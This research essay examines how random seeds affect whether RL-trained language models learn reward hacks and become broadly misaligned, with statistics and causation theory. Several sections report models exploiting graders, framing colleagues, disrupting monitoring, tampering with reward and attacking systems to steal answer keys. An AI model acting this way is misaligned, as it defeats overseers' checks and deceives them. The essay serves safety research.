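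A configuration mistake produced another pair of Olmo-7B runs, with the same fine-tuning on documents but a prompt that also described the exploits. The model gave misaligned responses on 44 per cent of the frame-colleague samples with one seed and 71 per cent with the other, a gap of 27 points. The average was 57.5 per cent with this prompt and 52 per cent without it, so the seed made far more difference than the prompt. A researcher with one run per setting could have found that the prompt raised the rate from 39 to 71 per cent, or that it lowered the rate from 65 to 44.

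Some of the variation may come from when each run was tested. Golechha and colleagues tested most runs at a hand-picked checkpoint just after hacking peaked. If misalignment fluctuates during a run, two runs with the same long-term tendency could differ at the selected checkpoints. Averaging over several neighbouring checkpoints would help separate lasting differences from temporary ones. Hacking may not explain all of the misalignment in these runs, because an Olmo-7B model trained in the same way but with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

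An average over several tests can hide such differences. Golechha and colleagues combine their tests into an overall score. The two Olmo-7B runs in the table score 12.8 and 10.0 per cent, and the two Olmo-32B runs score 6.3 and 5.7 per cent. Each score is the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because two other tests count as zero. In both pairs, the run that framed colleagues more often disrupted monitoring less often, which brought the overall scores closer together.

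The starting model may influence which form of misalignment appears, while the seed affects how often it appears. In every Olmo-7B run for which Golechha and colleagues list separate rates, the model framed colleagues far more often than it disrupted monitoring. The two GPT-OSS-20B runs they list showed the opposite pattern, disrupting monitoring at rates of 18 and 14 per cent and framing colleagues at 4 and 0 per cent. Similarly, chance affected the timing of exploits more than which one came first. But the lists include only runs that hacked, and for some settings only the most misaligned of those.

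### Does a late discovery lead to a different disposition?

Jose and Stastny repeated each of their recipes four or five times, which gives a better picture of the spread. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 24 steps on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would usually fail. The prompt contained hints about the exploits. Their misalignment score is the average of ten measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two are versions of the frame-colleague and monitor-disruption tests, and eight come from Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another over several turns and a judge scores the conversation.

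The five runs that started from the ordinary model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four other runs started from a version fine-tuned on about 56,000 documents that portrayed reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Jose and Stastny had hoped these documents would stop hacking from leading to wider misalignment, but these four runs scored higher, between 0.37 and 0.55.

The scores of the two groups don't overlap. Nine runs can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, and this division is the most extreme, so the probability of getting a result this strong by chance is 1/126, or 0.008. The documents therefore had a large enough effect to show despite variation between runs. That variation was still considerable, as the least and most misaligned of the four runs differed by 0.18. Sampling noise in the two tests with 100 samples explains little of this difference,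 because each test makes up a tenth of the score and an error of five percentage points changes the score by only 0.005. Noise in the Petri conversations could have contributed more.

Misalignment rose as the policy learned to hack, and runs that never learned to hack did not show this rise. Chance could therefore affect a model's disposition by determining whether a run discovers an exploit. When it does so seems to matter less. Jose and Stastny point out that GRPO makes almost no updates once every response uses the exploit, so each run gets roughly the same amount of reinforcement for hacking, whether it starts early or late. In the runs that began with the documents, misalignment stayed flat after the hacking rate levelled off.

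Deng and colleagues found that runs differed widely in when one exploit began. These differences may therefore lead to much smaller differences in disposition, as long as training continues until every run has made the transition.

The disposition also depends on the context in which the policy hacks. Jose and Stastny tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The models hacked just as much, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues tested six wordings of the prompt on Olmo-7B and found no clear benefit. This may be because their recipe differed from Jose and Stastny's in many ways, but they also ran each wording only once, so chance could have hidden an effect.

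### Runs that lose the exploit and relearn it

In several of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, reward and hacking both fell to near zero, and then the policy learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The clearest example was an Olmo-32B run on APPS, a set of programming problems. In another Olmo-32B run, where the prompt described the exploits, the policy learned to hack and then stopped hacking.

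Golechha and colleagues can't explain this cycle and don't know whether it is just a fault of the training process. Since reward fell along with hacking, the policy had not switched to honest solutions. A technical failure is therefore plausible, especially because their trainer updates the policy with responses generated by slightly older weights, which can destabilize training. Whatever the cause, two seeds compared at the same step could be at different stages of the cycle, which would exaggerate the lasting difference between them.

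Misalignment can also appear and disappear in supervised fine-tuning. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length between the datasets. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour, so misalignment was reversible at least in this setting.

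### Why the studies disagree

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no misalignment beyond hacking. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of software tasks with many different exploits. Both models learned to hack and also hacked on some unfamiliar tasks. They scored about zero on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed the monitor disruption test, as it had before training.

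Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke misalignment by telling the model during training that hacking is a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. The model hacked less for a while and then resumed, but its scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

The studies used very different recipes:

| Starting models | How the policy learned of the exploits | Training tasks | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
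| Anthropic's models (2025) | Documents or prompt | Anthropic's own programming environments | Strong on all tests |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents, prompt or both | Competitive programming with three exploits | Inconsistent, mostly on two tests |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt, with or without documents | 103 problems with wrong tests | Clear increase without inoculation |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | Discovery during training | Varied software tasks with many exploits | Almost none |

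They also differed in their algorithms, KL penalties and methods of judging responses. For example, Golechha and colleagues replaced the original judges with a stricter one, because the original judges counted confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned.

The studies in the table used different recipes, so a difference between two rows can't measure seed variance. Seed variance can still make the comparison unreliable, because a recipe with only one or two runs may have given an unusual result. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds and settings.

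The disagreement is smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that appears in two rows. Golechha and colleagues found that its misalignment rose only minimally when the prompt described the exploits, and fell when they combined the prompt with the documents. The choice of model may therefore explain much of the apparent contradiction. However, Yudelson and Ivanov could produce emergent misalignment with supervised fine-tuning in both of their models, including GPT-OSS-120B.

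Much smaller changes to the training recipe can also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of fine-tuning data from requests for advice to programming, or the reverse, sharply reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. The paper also casts doubt on the idea that emergent misalignment is a single disposition. It identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with misalignment after training on insecure code. Removing this direction from a copy of the model trained on bad medical advice made the copy more misaligned.

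Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to see reward hacking as one trait of a bad character, whereas a model that discovers many exploits on its own may learn a collection of separate tricks. Jose and Stastny's results give this some support, because documents that described hacking favourably still increased misalignment in repeated runs of the same model. The documents raised the monitor-disruption score before reinforcement learning, but the difference after training remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that test. Testing the explanation directly would also require runs without hints in the prompt.

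### How much do seeds matter in supervised fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning is a useful comparison because every run trains on the same examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets of harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests.

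Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, but how much depended on the seed. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73 per cent of the requests under one seed and 82 per cent under another. This range includes randomness in generating the answers as well as in training. With 440 requests, the standard error of each rate is about two percentage points, so five equally harmful models could easily spread over four or five points. The nine-point range is wider than that, but because it is the most extreme case, it overstates the typical effect of a seed.

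The training data had a larger effect. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers from Llama-3.2-1B itself, fine-tuning caused much less harm.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides evidence that runs can converge on similar behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad advice and varied the learning schedule to look for versions that fitted the data equally well without becoming misaligned, but found none. The largest difference in score between runs also shrank with more evaluation samples, as expected if most of that difference were noise. Although the runs behaved similarly, the researchers accept that they may have reached different internal solutions that all produce misalignment.

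In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the influence of seeds and pretraining on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination.

Most biases varied moderately between seeds, but some were near zero under one seed and much stronger under another. Across all the biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 by fine-tuning data and 0.014 at random, so even the pretraining groups overlapped heavily.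 They found the same ordering in models based on Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

The nine-point range in harmfulness is much smaller than the gaps of 26 and 27 points between Olmo-7B runs after reinforcement learning. But these figures come from different models and tests, and the BERT models differed by 66 points after supervised fine-tuning. So the training method alone doesn't determine how much seeds matter. It probably also depends on how far the training data constrain the tested behaviour. McCoy and colleagues tested sentences that ordinary accuracy hardly depended on, so runs were free to differ on them. Training on programming problems likewise does little to constrain whether a model frames a colleague.

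### Evidence from a larger model

Anthropic has also studied reward hacking at a scale closer to that of its products. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. The resulting model, which they call Hacker-Opus, attacked outside computer systems in simulations to steal an answer key, and it tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made such attacks.

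Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misaligned action would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no signs that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. Hacker-Opus was severely misaligned, but it doesn't fit Hubinger's description of a deceptive model, which would need a goal that extends beyond the episode.

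Qi and colleagues describe one trained model. The comparison with the earlier version makes reward hacking a plausible cause of the attacks, but it can't show whether the limits on the model's misalignment are a regular result of this kind of training or would differ with another seed.

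## How many runs does it take to tell chance from cause?

A single trained model shows what a recipe can produce, but not how often. To measure the frequency, a researcher has to repeat the run with new seeds and separate real differences between the models from measurement error. The number of runs needed depends largely on whether the trait being studied varies by degree or is all or nothing.

### Differences between runs and noise within them

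Suppose a researcher trains several models with one recipe and samples n responses from each to estimate how often it misbehaves. Even models with identical true rates would give different estimates, because each estimate comes from a finite sample. Unlike the sources of randomness in training, these two kinds of variation simply add:

variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average of p(1 − p)/n

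Suppose five runs have measured rates of 12, 18, 20, 25 and 30 per cent, each based on 100 responses. The variance of these rates is 47 squared percentage points. Sampling noise accounts for about 16 of that, which leaves 31 for real differences between the models, or a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If all five models had the same true rate, their measured rates would vary this much only about one time in 40.

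The average of the five rates is 21 per cent, with a standard error of 3.1 points. Treating all 500 responses as coming from one model would give a standard error of 1.8 points, which is too small because the recipe produced only five models. Sampling unlimited responses from the same five models would reduce the standard error from 3.1 to 2.5 points, while training five more models and sampling 100 responses from each would reduce it to about 2.2.

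Results can vary widely between runs even when the noise within each run is small. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds each. Its measure of whether a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the accuracy objective, and between +0.063 and +0.110 for the faithful-reasoning objective. Every run differed significantly from its own controls, yet the effect of the accuracy objective changed sign with the seed. The averages for the two objectives differ by 0.056, less than a third of the range across the accuracy runs.

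In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe finding this problem late in a project to fine-tune open models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data, they trained one version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent on their Greek benchmark. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

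They put the usual sampling error for a test of 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and call the training variance roughly twice as large. They don't state which measure of spread they are comparing, but the 7.7-point range is a little over twice 3.4. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes at the 5 per cent level with 90 per cent power, they calculate that each recipe needs about

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]² runs

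where σ is the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points in their case. That comes to 11 runs per recipe for an effect of 6.3 points and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. These numbers are themselves uncertain, because three runs are compatible with any σ from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

These runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the figures don't apply directly to reinforcement learning, but they show that seeds can affect one trait much more than another. The share of answers missing the required final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent across the three models, yet all three reasoned in Greek and at similar length (132 to 152 words). Researchers therefore have to measure seed variance separately for each trait they study.

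### Traits that only some runs acquire

An average and an error bar can be misleading when a trait is all or nothing. Suppose two of three runs never use an exploit and the third uses it 45 per cent of the time. The average is 15 per cent, which describes none of the runs, and the standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −50 to 80 per cent. It is more informative to report how many runs acquired the trait and how strongly those runs show it.

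To estimate the share of a recipe's runs that acquire a trait, a researcher should count each run as one observation, however many responses are sampled from it. If the true share is q, the probability that none of R runs acquires the trait is (1 − q)^R. Setting this probability to 5 per cent and solving for q gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/R), the highest share still compatible with finding the trait in none of the runs.

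| Runs, all without the trait | Highest compatible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three clean runs are thus compatible with a recipe that usually produces the trait.

Comparing two recipes also takes more than three runs each. Even if all three runs of one recipe acquire the trait and none of the other's do, the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.10. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs have the trait, and two of them separate the recipes completely, one in each direction.

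| Runs per recipe | p if all runs of one recipe and none of the other acquire the trait | p if all runs of one and one run of the other do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.048 |

With four runs per recipe, a comparison can reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 only if every run of one recipe shows the outcome and no run of the other does. Five runs per recipe allow one exception. But if the true rates are 80 and 20 per cent, a comparison with five runs per recipe will reach the threshold only 38 per cent of the time, and one with ten runs per recipe about 64 per cent of the time.

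*Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) deals with a small sample by deciding in advance how to interpret further runs. A shift in how well the models predicted code appeared in two of three seeds, which the paper calls ambiguous. It plans two more seeds and will treat the shift as replicated if at least four of the five show it, as not replicated if at most two do, and as still ambiguous if three do. The rule prevents the researchers from choosing an interpretation after seeing the new results, but it can't make up for the small number of runs. If the shift occurs in two thirds of runs, there is a 44 per cent chance that both new seeds will show it and an equal chance that the result will remain ambiguous.

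### Three seeds per countermeasure

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda compared ways to stop a model from learning a reward exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on programming problems with the same loophole that Deng and colleagues studied, in which the model can replace the function that tests its code. They counted a response as reward hacking only if it passed its own test but failed the real ones. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to in 0.09 per cent of responses. Without a countermeasure, the model learned the exploit in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in about 79 per cent of test responses.

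The main countermeasures used a monitor to flag exploits during training. In one version, flagged responses received a penalty that cancelled the reward for a correct solution. In the other, called screening, the trainer left flagged responses out of the update. Wong and colleagues tried both with five monitors: a perfect one based on the real tests, two copies of it with errors added to lower accuracy to 90 and 70 per cent, a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and another language model acting as judge. They ran each of the ten combinations with three seeds.

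Most of these 30 runs either stayed almost free of hacking or ended with hacking rates of 40 to 60 per cent. With the 90 per cent accurate monitor and a penalty, the average hacking rate was 15 per cent, but only one of the three runs had learned to hack, so its rate must have been about 45 per cent, as in the example above.

The significance tests in *Steering RL Training* don't account for this variation. For each test problem, Wong and colleagues averaged the results over all three seeds and ten responses per seed, then compared these averages between conditions. This shows whether the three models in one condition behave differently from the three in another, but not whether new runs would show the same difference. One hacked run can raise the average on most problems and make the whole condition look significantly worse.

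Counting runs supports a more cautious conclusion. Hacking exceeded 20 per cent in one of the 15 penalty runs and four of the 15 screening runs, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three. Both methods still did better than no countermeasure, under which all three runs hacked (p = 0.005 for penalties and 0.04 for screening, by Fisher's exact test). However, calculating these p-values involved pooling runs from the five monitors, as if the monitors were equally good.

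The small number of runs also weakens the evidence for one of the more surprising results. The penalty worked in all three runs with the probe, which was only 80 per cent accurate during training, but failed in one of three runs with the 90 per cent accurate monitor. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect early signs of hacking, but say this needs further work. Chance alone could explain a difference of one failure in three runs.

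The run that failed under the 90 per cent accurate monitor shows how chance and cause can work together. A correct solution earned 3 points and the right format 0.5. A flagged exploit kept only the 0.5 for format, while one that the monitor missed earned the full 3.5. On average, an exploit therefore earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Under all three seeds, a wrong answer in the right format earned a reward of 0.5, so using the exploit earned more than failing honestly. In the run that failed, the monitor missed a few exploits around step 50, which raised the average reward for hacking. By about step 100, exploits made up roughly a fifth of all responses.

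The flaw in the reward made the failure possible, and chance probably determined which run it appeared in. Wong and colleagues calculate that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points would reduce the average reward for an exploit to −0.10, which would probably prevent this failure. The larger penalty would also punish honest solutions more when the monitor flags them by mistake. Someone who saw only the two clean runs would have had no reason to check the size of the penalty.

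Wong and colleagues call multiple seeds critical because they saw each type of failure in only one or two runs. They report that a single run would often have led them to the wrong conclusion. If a countermeasure fails in a third of runs, a single test run has a two-in-three chance of showing no failure, and three test runs have about a 30 per cent chance of showing none.

### Could the difference come from the test?

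Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that much of the variation between runs reflects the limited size of the test set. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

Jordan then divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half scored no better than average on the second. Each run made mistakes on a somewhat different set of images, but knowing that a run got one image wrong barely helped predict how it would do on the others. A run could therefore do well on a particular test without being a better classifier.

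To estimate the real differences, Jordan subtracts the variance that such independent errors would produce:

estimated true variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test scores − (sum of item variances)/n²]

Here n is the number of test items, and each item's variance measures how often runs disagree on it. The calculation is much like the earlier subtraction of sampling noise, except that the noise now comes from which items are in the test. The resulting standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points.

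Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds and found a similar contrast between overall scores and individual answers. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points across the seeds, but two runs typically disagreed on about 5 per cent of the questions.

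Jordan found two exceptions where runs really did differ, and the first was unstable training. When he fine-tuned BERT-large 1,000 times on a language task, the standard deviation of test scores was 2.24 points, and 2.08 remained after the correction. For the smaller BERT-base, the correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.21. The other exception was testing on data unlike the training data. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, had a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

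Tests of a model's disposition usually fall under the second exception, because researchers deliberately choose situations unlike the training tasks. A limited test set also cannot explain why one run hacks 45 per cent of the time and two others almost never do. Jordan's objection matters more for small differences on short tests.

Sampling a single scenario many times may not show whether two runs differ in disposition, because a disposition should appear across many scenarios. Golechha and colleagues' two Olmo-7B runs did differ in how often they framed a colleague. But if each run has its own quirks in each scenario, as Jordan's classifiers do with individual images, the two runs could have almost the same average over a hundred scenarios.

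Jordan's test could help. A researcher would train ten or more models, split a large set of scenarios in half, and check whether the models that misbehave most in one half also misbehave most in the other. If they do, the models differ in something broader than their responses to particular scenarios.

### When does a run's outcome become fixed?

Repeating whole runs shows how often a trait arises, but not when a particular run became likely to acquire it. Restarting from checkpoints can show this:

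1. Save the full state of training at regular intervals, including the optimizer's record of recent updates.
2. Start several new runs from each checkpoint, with new seeds but the same recipe, and train them to the original end point.
3. Plot the share of restarted runs that acquire the trait against the step of the checkpoint.

If the starting policy already makes an exploit almost inevitable, the share will be close to 100 per cent from the first checkpoint. If the outcome depends on one lucky discovery, the share will stay low until that discovery and then jump. A slow rise would suggest that many small events contributed.

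The choice of run to restart can bias the results. If 30 per cent of all runs acquire a trait, then the share of restarts from step 100 that acquire it will also average 30 per cent across many original runs, though it will be higher for some runs and lower for others. A run chosen because it acquired the trait must end at 100 per cent, so its curve has to rise at some point. Also restarting a run that did not acquire the trait would show whether it had ever come close.

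Restarting from checkpoints takes a lot of compute but is feasible for small models. Ten restarts from each of ten checkpoints make 100 runs, which average about half the original length. A full run in Wong and colleagues' setup took about three hours on four H200 processors, so the experiment would take about 600 GPU-hours. Ten restarts per checkpoint still give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. Testing the middle checkpoint first, and then only the half of training in which the success rate changes most, would take less compute.

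### Replaying evolution

Biologists have used the same method on bacteria. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations from the same strain of *E. coli* and kept them on a small amount of glucose. Their growth liquid also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so just before generation 31,500. The laboratory had been freezing samples of each population every 500 generations, so the researchers had checkpoints to return to.

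*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) investigated why the ability had appeared so late and in only one population. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes two possible explanations. The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have been needed to make the final step possible. Under the first explanation, bacteria from every stage before the change should have been equally unlikely to evolve the ability.

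Blount found no bacteria that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability, though it remained very rare. He concluded that earlier mutations had raised the chance of the final one. Genetic analysis suggested that at least two such mutations were involved, so the change probably didn't depend on a single turning point.

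In January 2003, this population's flask became unusually cloudy, which had always meant contamination before, so the researchers discarded it and restarted the population in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. It became cloudy again within three weeks. That sample already contained bacteria that could use citrate, so the restart shows how repeatable their later spread was, but not how the ability first arose.

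*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that "contingency" can mean either that an event is unlikely or that it depends on an earlier one. Restarts can separate the two, because an earlier event that matters will change the share of successes from that point on, but they don't identify the event. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that the full set of events that prepared the way for citrate use was still unknown. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no other population in the experiment had evolved the ability in the two decades since. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, also used restarts to study why the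 bacteria that couldn't use citrate later died out.

### Restarts in language-model training

Some experiments on language models come close to this design. Beigi and colleagues branched several training runs from one checkpoint, but they changed the grader instead of the seed. Their results show how a new reward affects a partly trained policy, but they don't show how likely the original outcome was from that checkpoint.

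*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares separately pretrained models at successive checkpoints. After a brief initial phase, the models' predictions became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did so. Two runs that differ at a checkpoint may therefore end up alike, and only restarts can show how likely each run was to reach its final state.

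Saved models for such an experiment already exist in pretraining. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) analysed nine published runs of Pythia-14M, a very small open model, at all 154 checkpoints. Restarting these runs to try out the method would take little compute, but pretraining uses fixed text, so it would not show how a policy's own responses shape its later training in reinforcement learning. An experiment on reward hacking would need checkpoints from reinforcement learning runs, ideally including some that found the exploit and some that didn't.

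### Retraining and choosing among runs

A developer who finds an unwanted trait may retrain the model with a new seed. If the trait returns, that is fairly strong evidence that the recipe is at fault. With the trait in two runs out of two, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the recipe produces it in at least 22 per cent of runs. If the trait doesn't return, the new model has passed the test, but the developer has learned little about the recipe, which may still produce the trait in most runs. The new model also needs a full set of tests, because the new seed may have changed other traits.

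Choosing the best of several runs helps only to the extent that the runs really differ. In the five-run example at the start of this section, real differences made up about two thirds of the measured variance. The best run had a measured rate of 12 per cent, 9 points below the average, but its true rate is probably nearer 15 per cent. Choosing the best run would have achieved almost nothing for Jordan's image classifiers, but it would have produced a better model for BERT-large.

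Selection also favours models that pass the particular test used. Suppose 20 per cent of a recipe's runs misbehave on the test, 5 per cent behave well on it but misbehave elsewhere, and 75 per cent behave well everywhere. A developer who keeps only runs that pass will reduce the share of bad models from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the test can't detect the bad models that remain, so repeating it on the chosen model will only confirm that the model passes.

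A second test can catch some of these models if it covers different situations and the developer doesn't use it to choose among runs. If the developer keeps training new models until one passes both tests, the second test becomes part of the selection too, and the developer needs a third to check the result.

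## What would it mean for one episode to have caused a trait?

Restarting a run from its checkpoints can narrow down when the run became likely to acquire a trait, but a single training step may contain hundreds of episodes. A developer who finds a rewarded exploit in the logs at about that point will be tempted to say that this episode caused the trait. That could be an answer to any of three questions:

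- Would this run have lacked the trait without the episode?
- Did the episode make the trait more probable, given all the ways training could have continued?
- How often does the recipe produce the trait at all?

Philosophers similarly distinguish actual causation, which concerns how one case played out, from general causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses smoking as an example. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, and it is true even though many smokers never get the disease. The claim that Jill's smoking caused her cancer is about one person, and it implies that she smoked and got cancer. The question about the recipe is like the general claim, and the question about this run is like the claim about Jill. The question about probability concerns a single event but many possible futures.

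We don't need to decide which of the three is really about causation. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) argues that philosophers should try to capture the many ways events are bound together, rather than a single causal relation.

### An exploit at step 40

Suppose a run lasts 300 steps and the policy first samples a certain exploit at step 40. Assume for now that one rewarded instance is always enough for the exploit to take over by the end. A developer goes back to step 40, deletes the episode before it can change the weights, and lets training continue. If new instances occur independently at an average rate of λ per step, the chance that none occurs in the remaining 260 steps is exp(−260λ).

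| New instances per step | Expected after step 40 | Chance that deletion prevents the trait | Share of all runs that acquire the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | practically none | practically all |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 7% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 77% | 26% |

If such an episode has a 0.1 probability of occurring at each step, another turns up after about ten steps on average, so deleting one only delays the trait. The episode hardly changed the trait's probability, and practically every other run of the recipe acquires the trait too. If the probability is 0.001 per step, deletion probably prevents the trait. In that case the episode raised the trait's probability from 23 per cent to 100, although only about a quarter of all runs acquire it. The rarer a trait is across runs, the more a single episode is likely to have raised its probability in a run that has it.

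The log of a single run is weak evidence for which case applies. A first sighting at exactly step 40 is unlikely at either rate, and only about twice as likely at 0.1 per step as at 0.001. Sampling more responses from the policy just before step 40 would help. With 256 episodes per step, the higher rate means one exploit in 2,560 responses and the lower rate means one in 256,000. A sample of 10,000 responses would therefore contain about four exploits at the higher rate and almost certainly none at the lower.

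Whether deleting the episode would prevent the trait also depends on when training stops. If the probability of another instance is 0.001 per step, a run of 3,000 steps has only a 5 per cent chance of containing no further instance after step 40.

So far, the chance that deleting the episode prevents the trait equals the amount by which the episode raises the trait's probability. The two differ once a rewarded exploit can fail to catch on. Suppose the episode has a 50 per cent chance of starting a takeover, and the run has an independent 23 per cent chance of acquiring the trait some other way. The episode then raises the trait's probability from 23 to 61 per cent. But if the run did acquire the trait, the chance that it would have lacked it without the episode is (0.5 × 0.77)/0.61, or about 63 per cent. This is higher than the 38-point rise because the trait's appearance is evidence that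 the episode caught on.

### When another episode would have done the same

In the standard analysis, from the philosopher David Lewis's *Causation* (1973), one actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Lewis took such dependence to be sufficient for causation but not necessary, because in cases of preemption a backup would have produced the same effect had the actual cause been absent.

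The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates preemption with two assassins aiming at a dictator. One fires and kills him, so the other holds back. The first assassin caused the dictator's death even though he would have died without her shot.

The exploit at step 40 is like an assassin who kills the target while a backup stands ready. It caused the trait, but the trait would probably have developed without it, because a policy that produces the exploit at a rate of 0.1 instances per step would be expected to produce it again within about ten steps. The backup here is the policy's tendency to produce the exploit, rather than any particular later episode.

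Lewis's solution was to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the backup assassin has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. In training, the backups are later episodes that could reinforce the same habit, and they remain available. If the policy's newly reinforced habit vanished at step 60, there would still be plenty of time for one of them to reinforce it again.

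A chain of dependence still exists if its links are short enough. A replacement takes about ten steps to appear, so from step 61 to the end of the run, the policy's habit at each step depends on its habit at the step before. By Lewis's definition, the episode at step 40 therefore caused the trait, even though the run would almost certainly have acquired it anyway.

This answer assumes that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, which some philosophers dispute. In Ned Hall's counterexample, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking lets him keep walking. It seems wrong to say that the boulder caused him to keep walking. Similarly, suppose an exploit at step 40 alerts the developer, who repairs the grader, and as a result the final policy is honest. Each event causes the next, but few people would say that the exploit caused the honesty.

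Another approach is to hold fixed the fact that the backup had no effect. In a second example of Hall's, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as the cause. The equivalent for training is to delete the episode at step 40 and also rule out any replacement. The run then lacks the trait, whether replacements would have come at a rate of 0.1 or 0.001 per step. The episode counts as a cause at either rate, so the developer can't use this test to find out whether deleting the episode would have helped.

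Part of the disagreement is about what the effect is. The episode at step 40 may not have caused the run to have the trait at step 300, but it did cause the trait to appear about ten steps sooner. Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about a forest that would have burned in January but, because it rained in December, burned in February instead. We would ordinarily say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire.

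Lewis rejected the general policy of treating a delayed event as a different event. Under that policy, rain that delays a fire from January to February is a cause of the February fire, but a big dinner that makes a poison work more slowly is also a cause of the victim's death.

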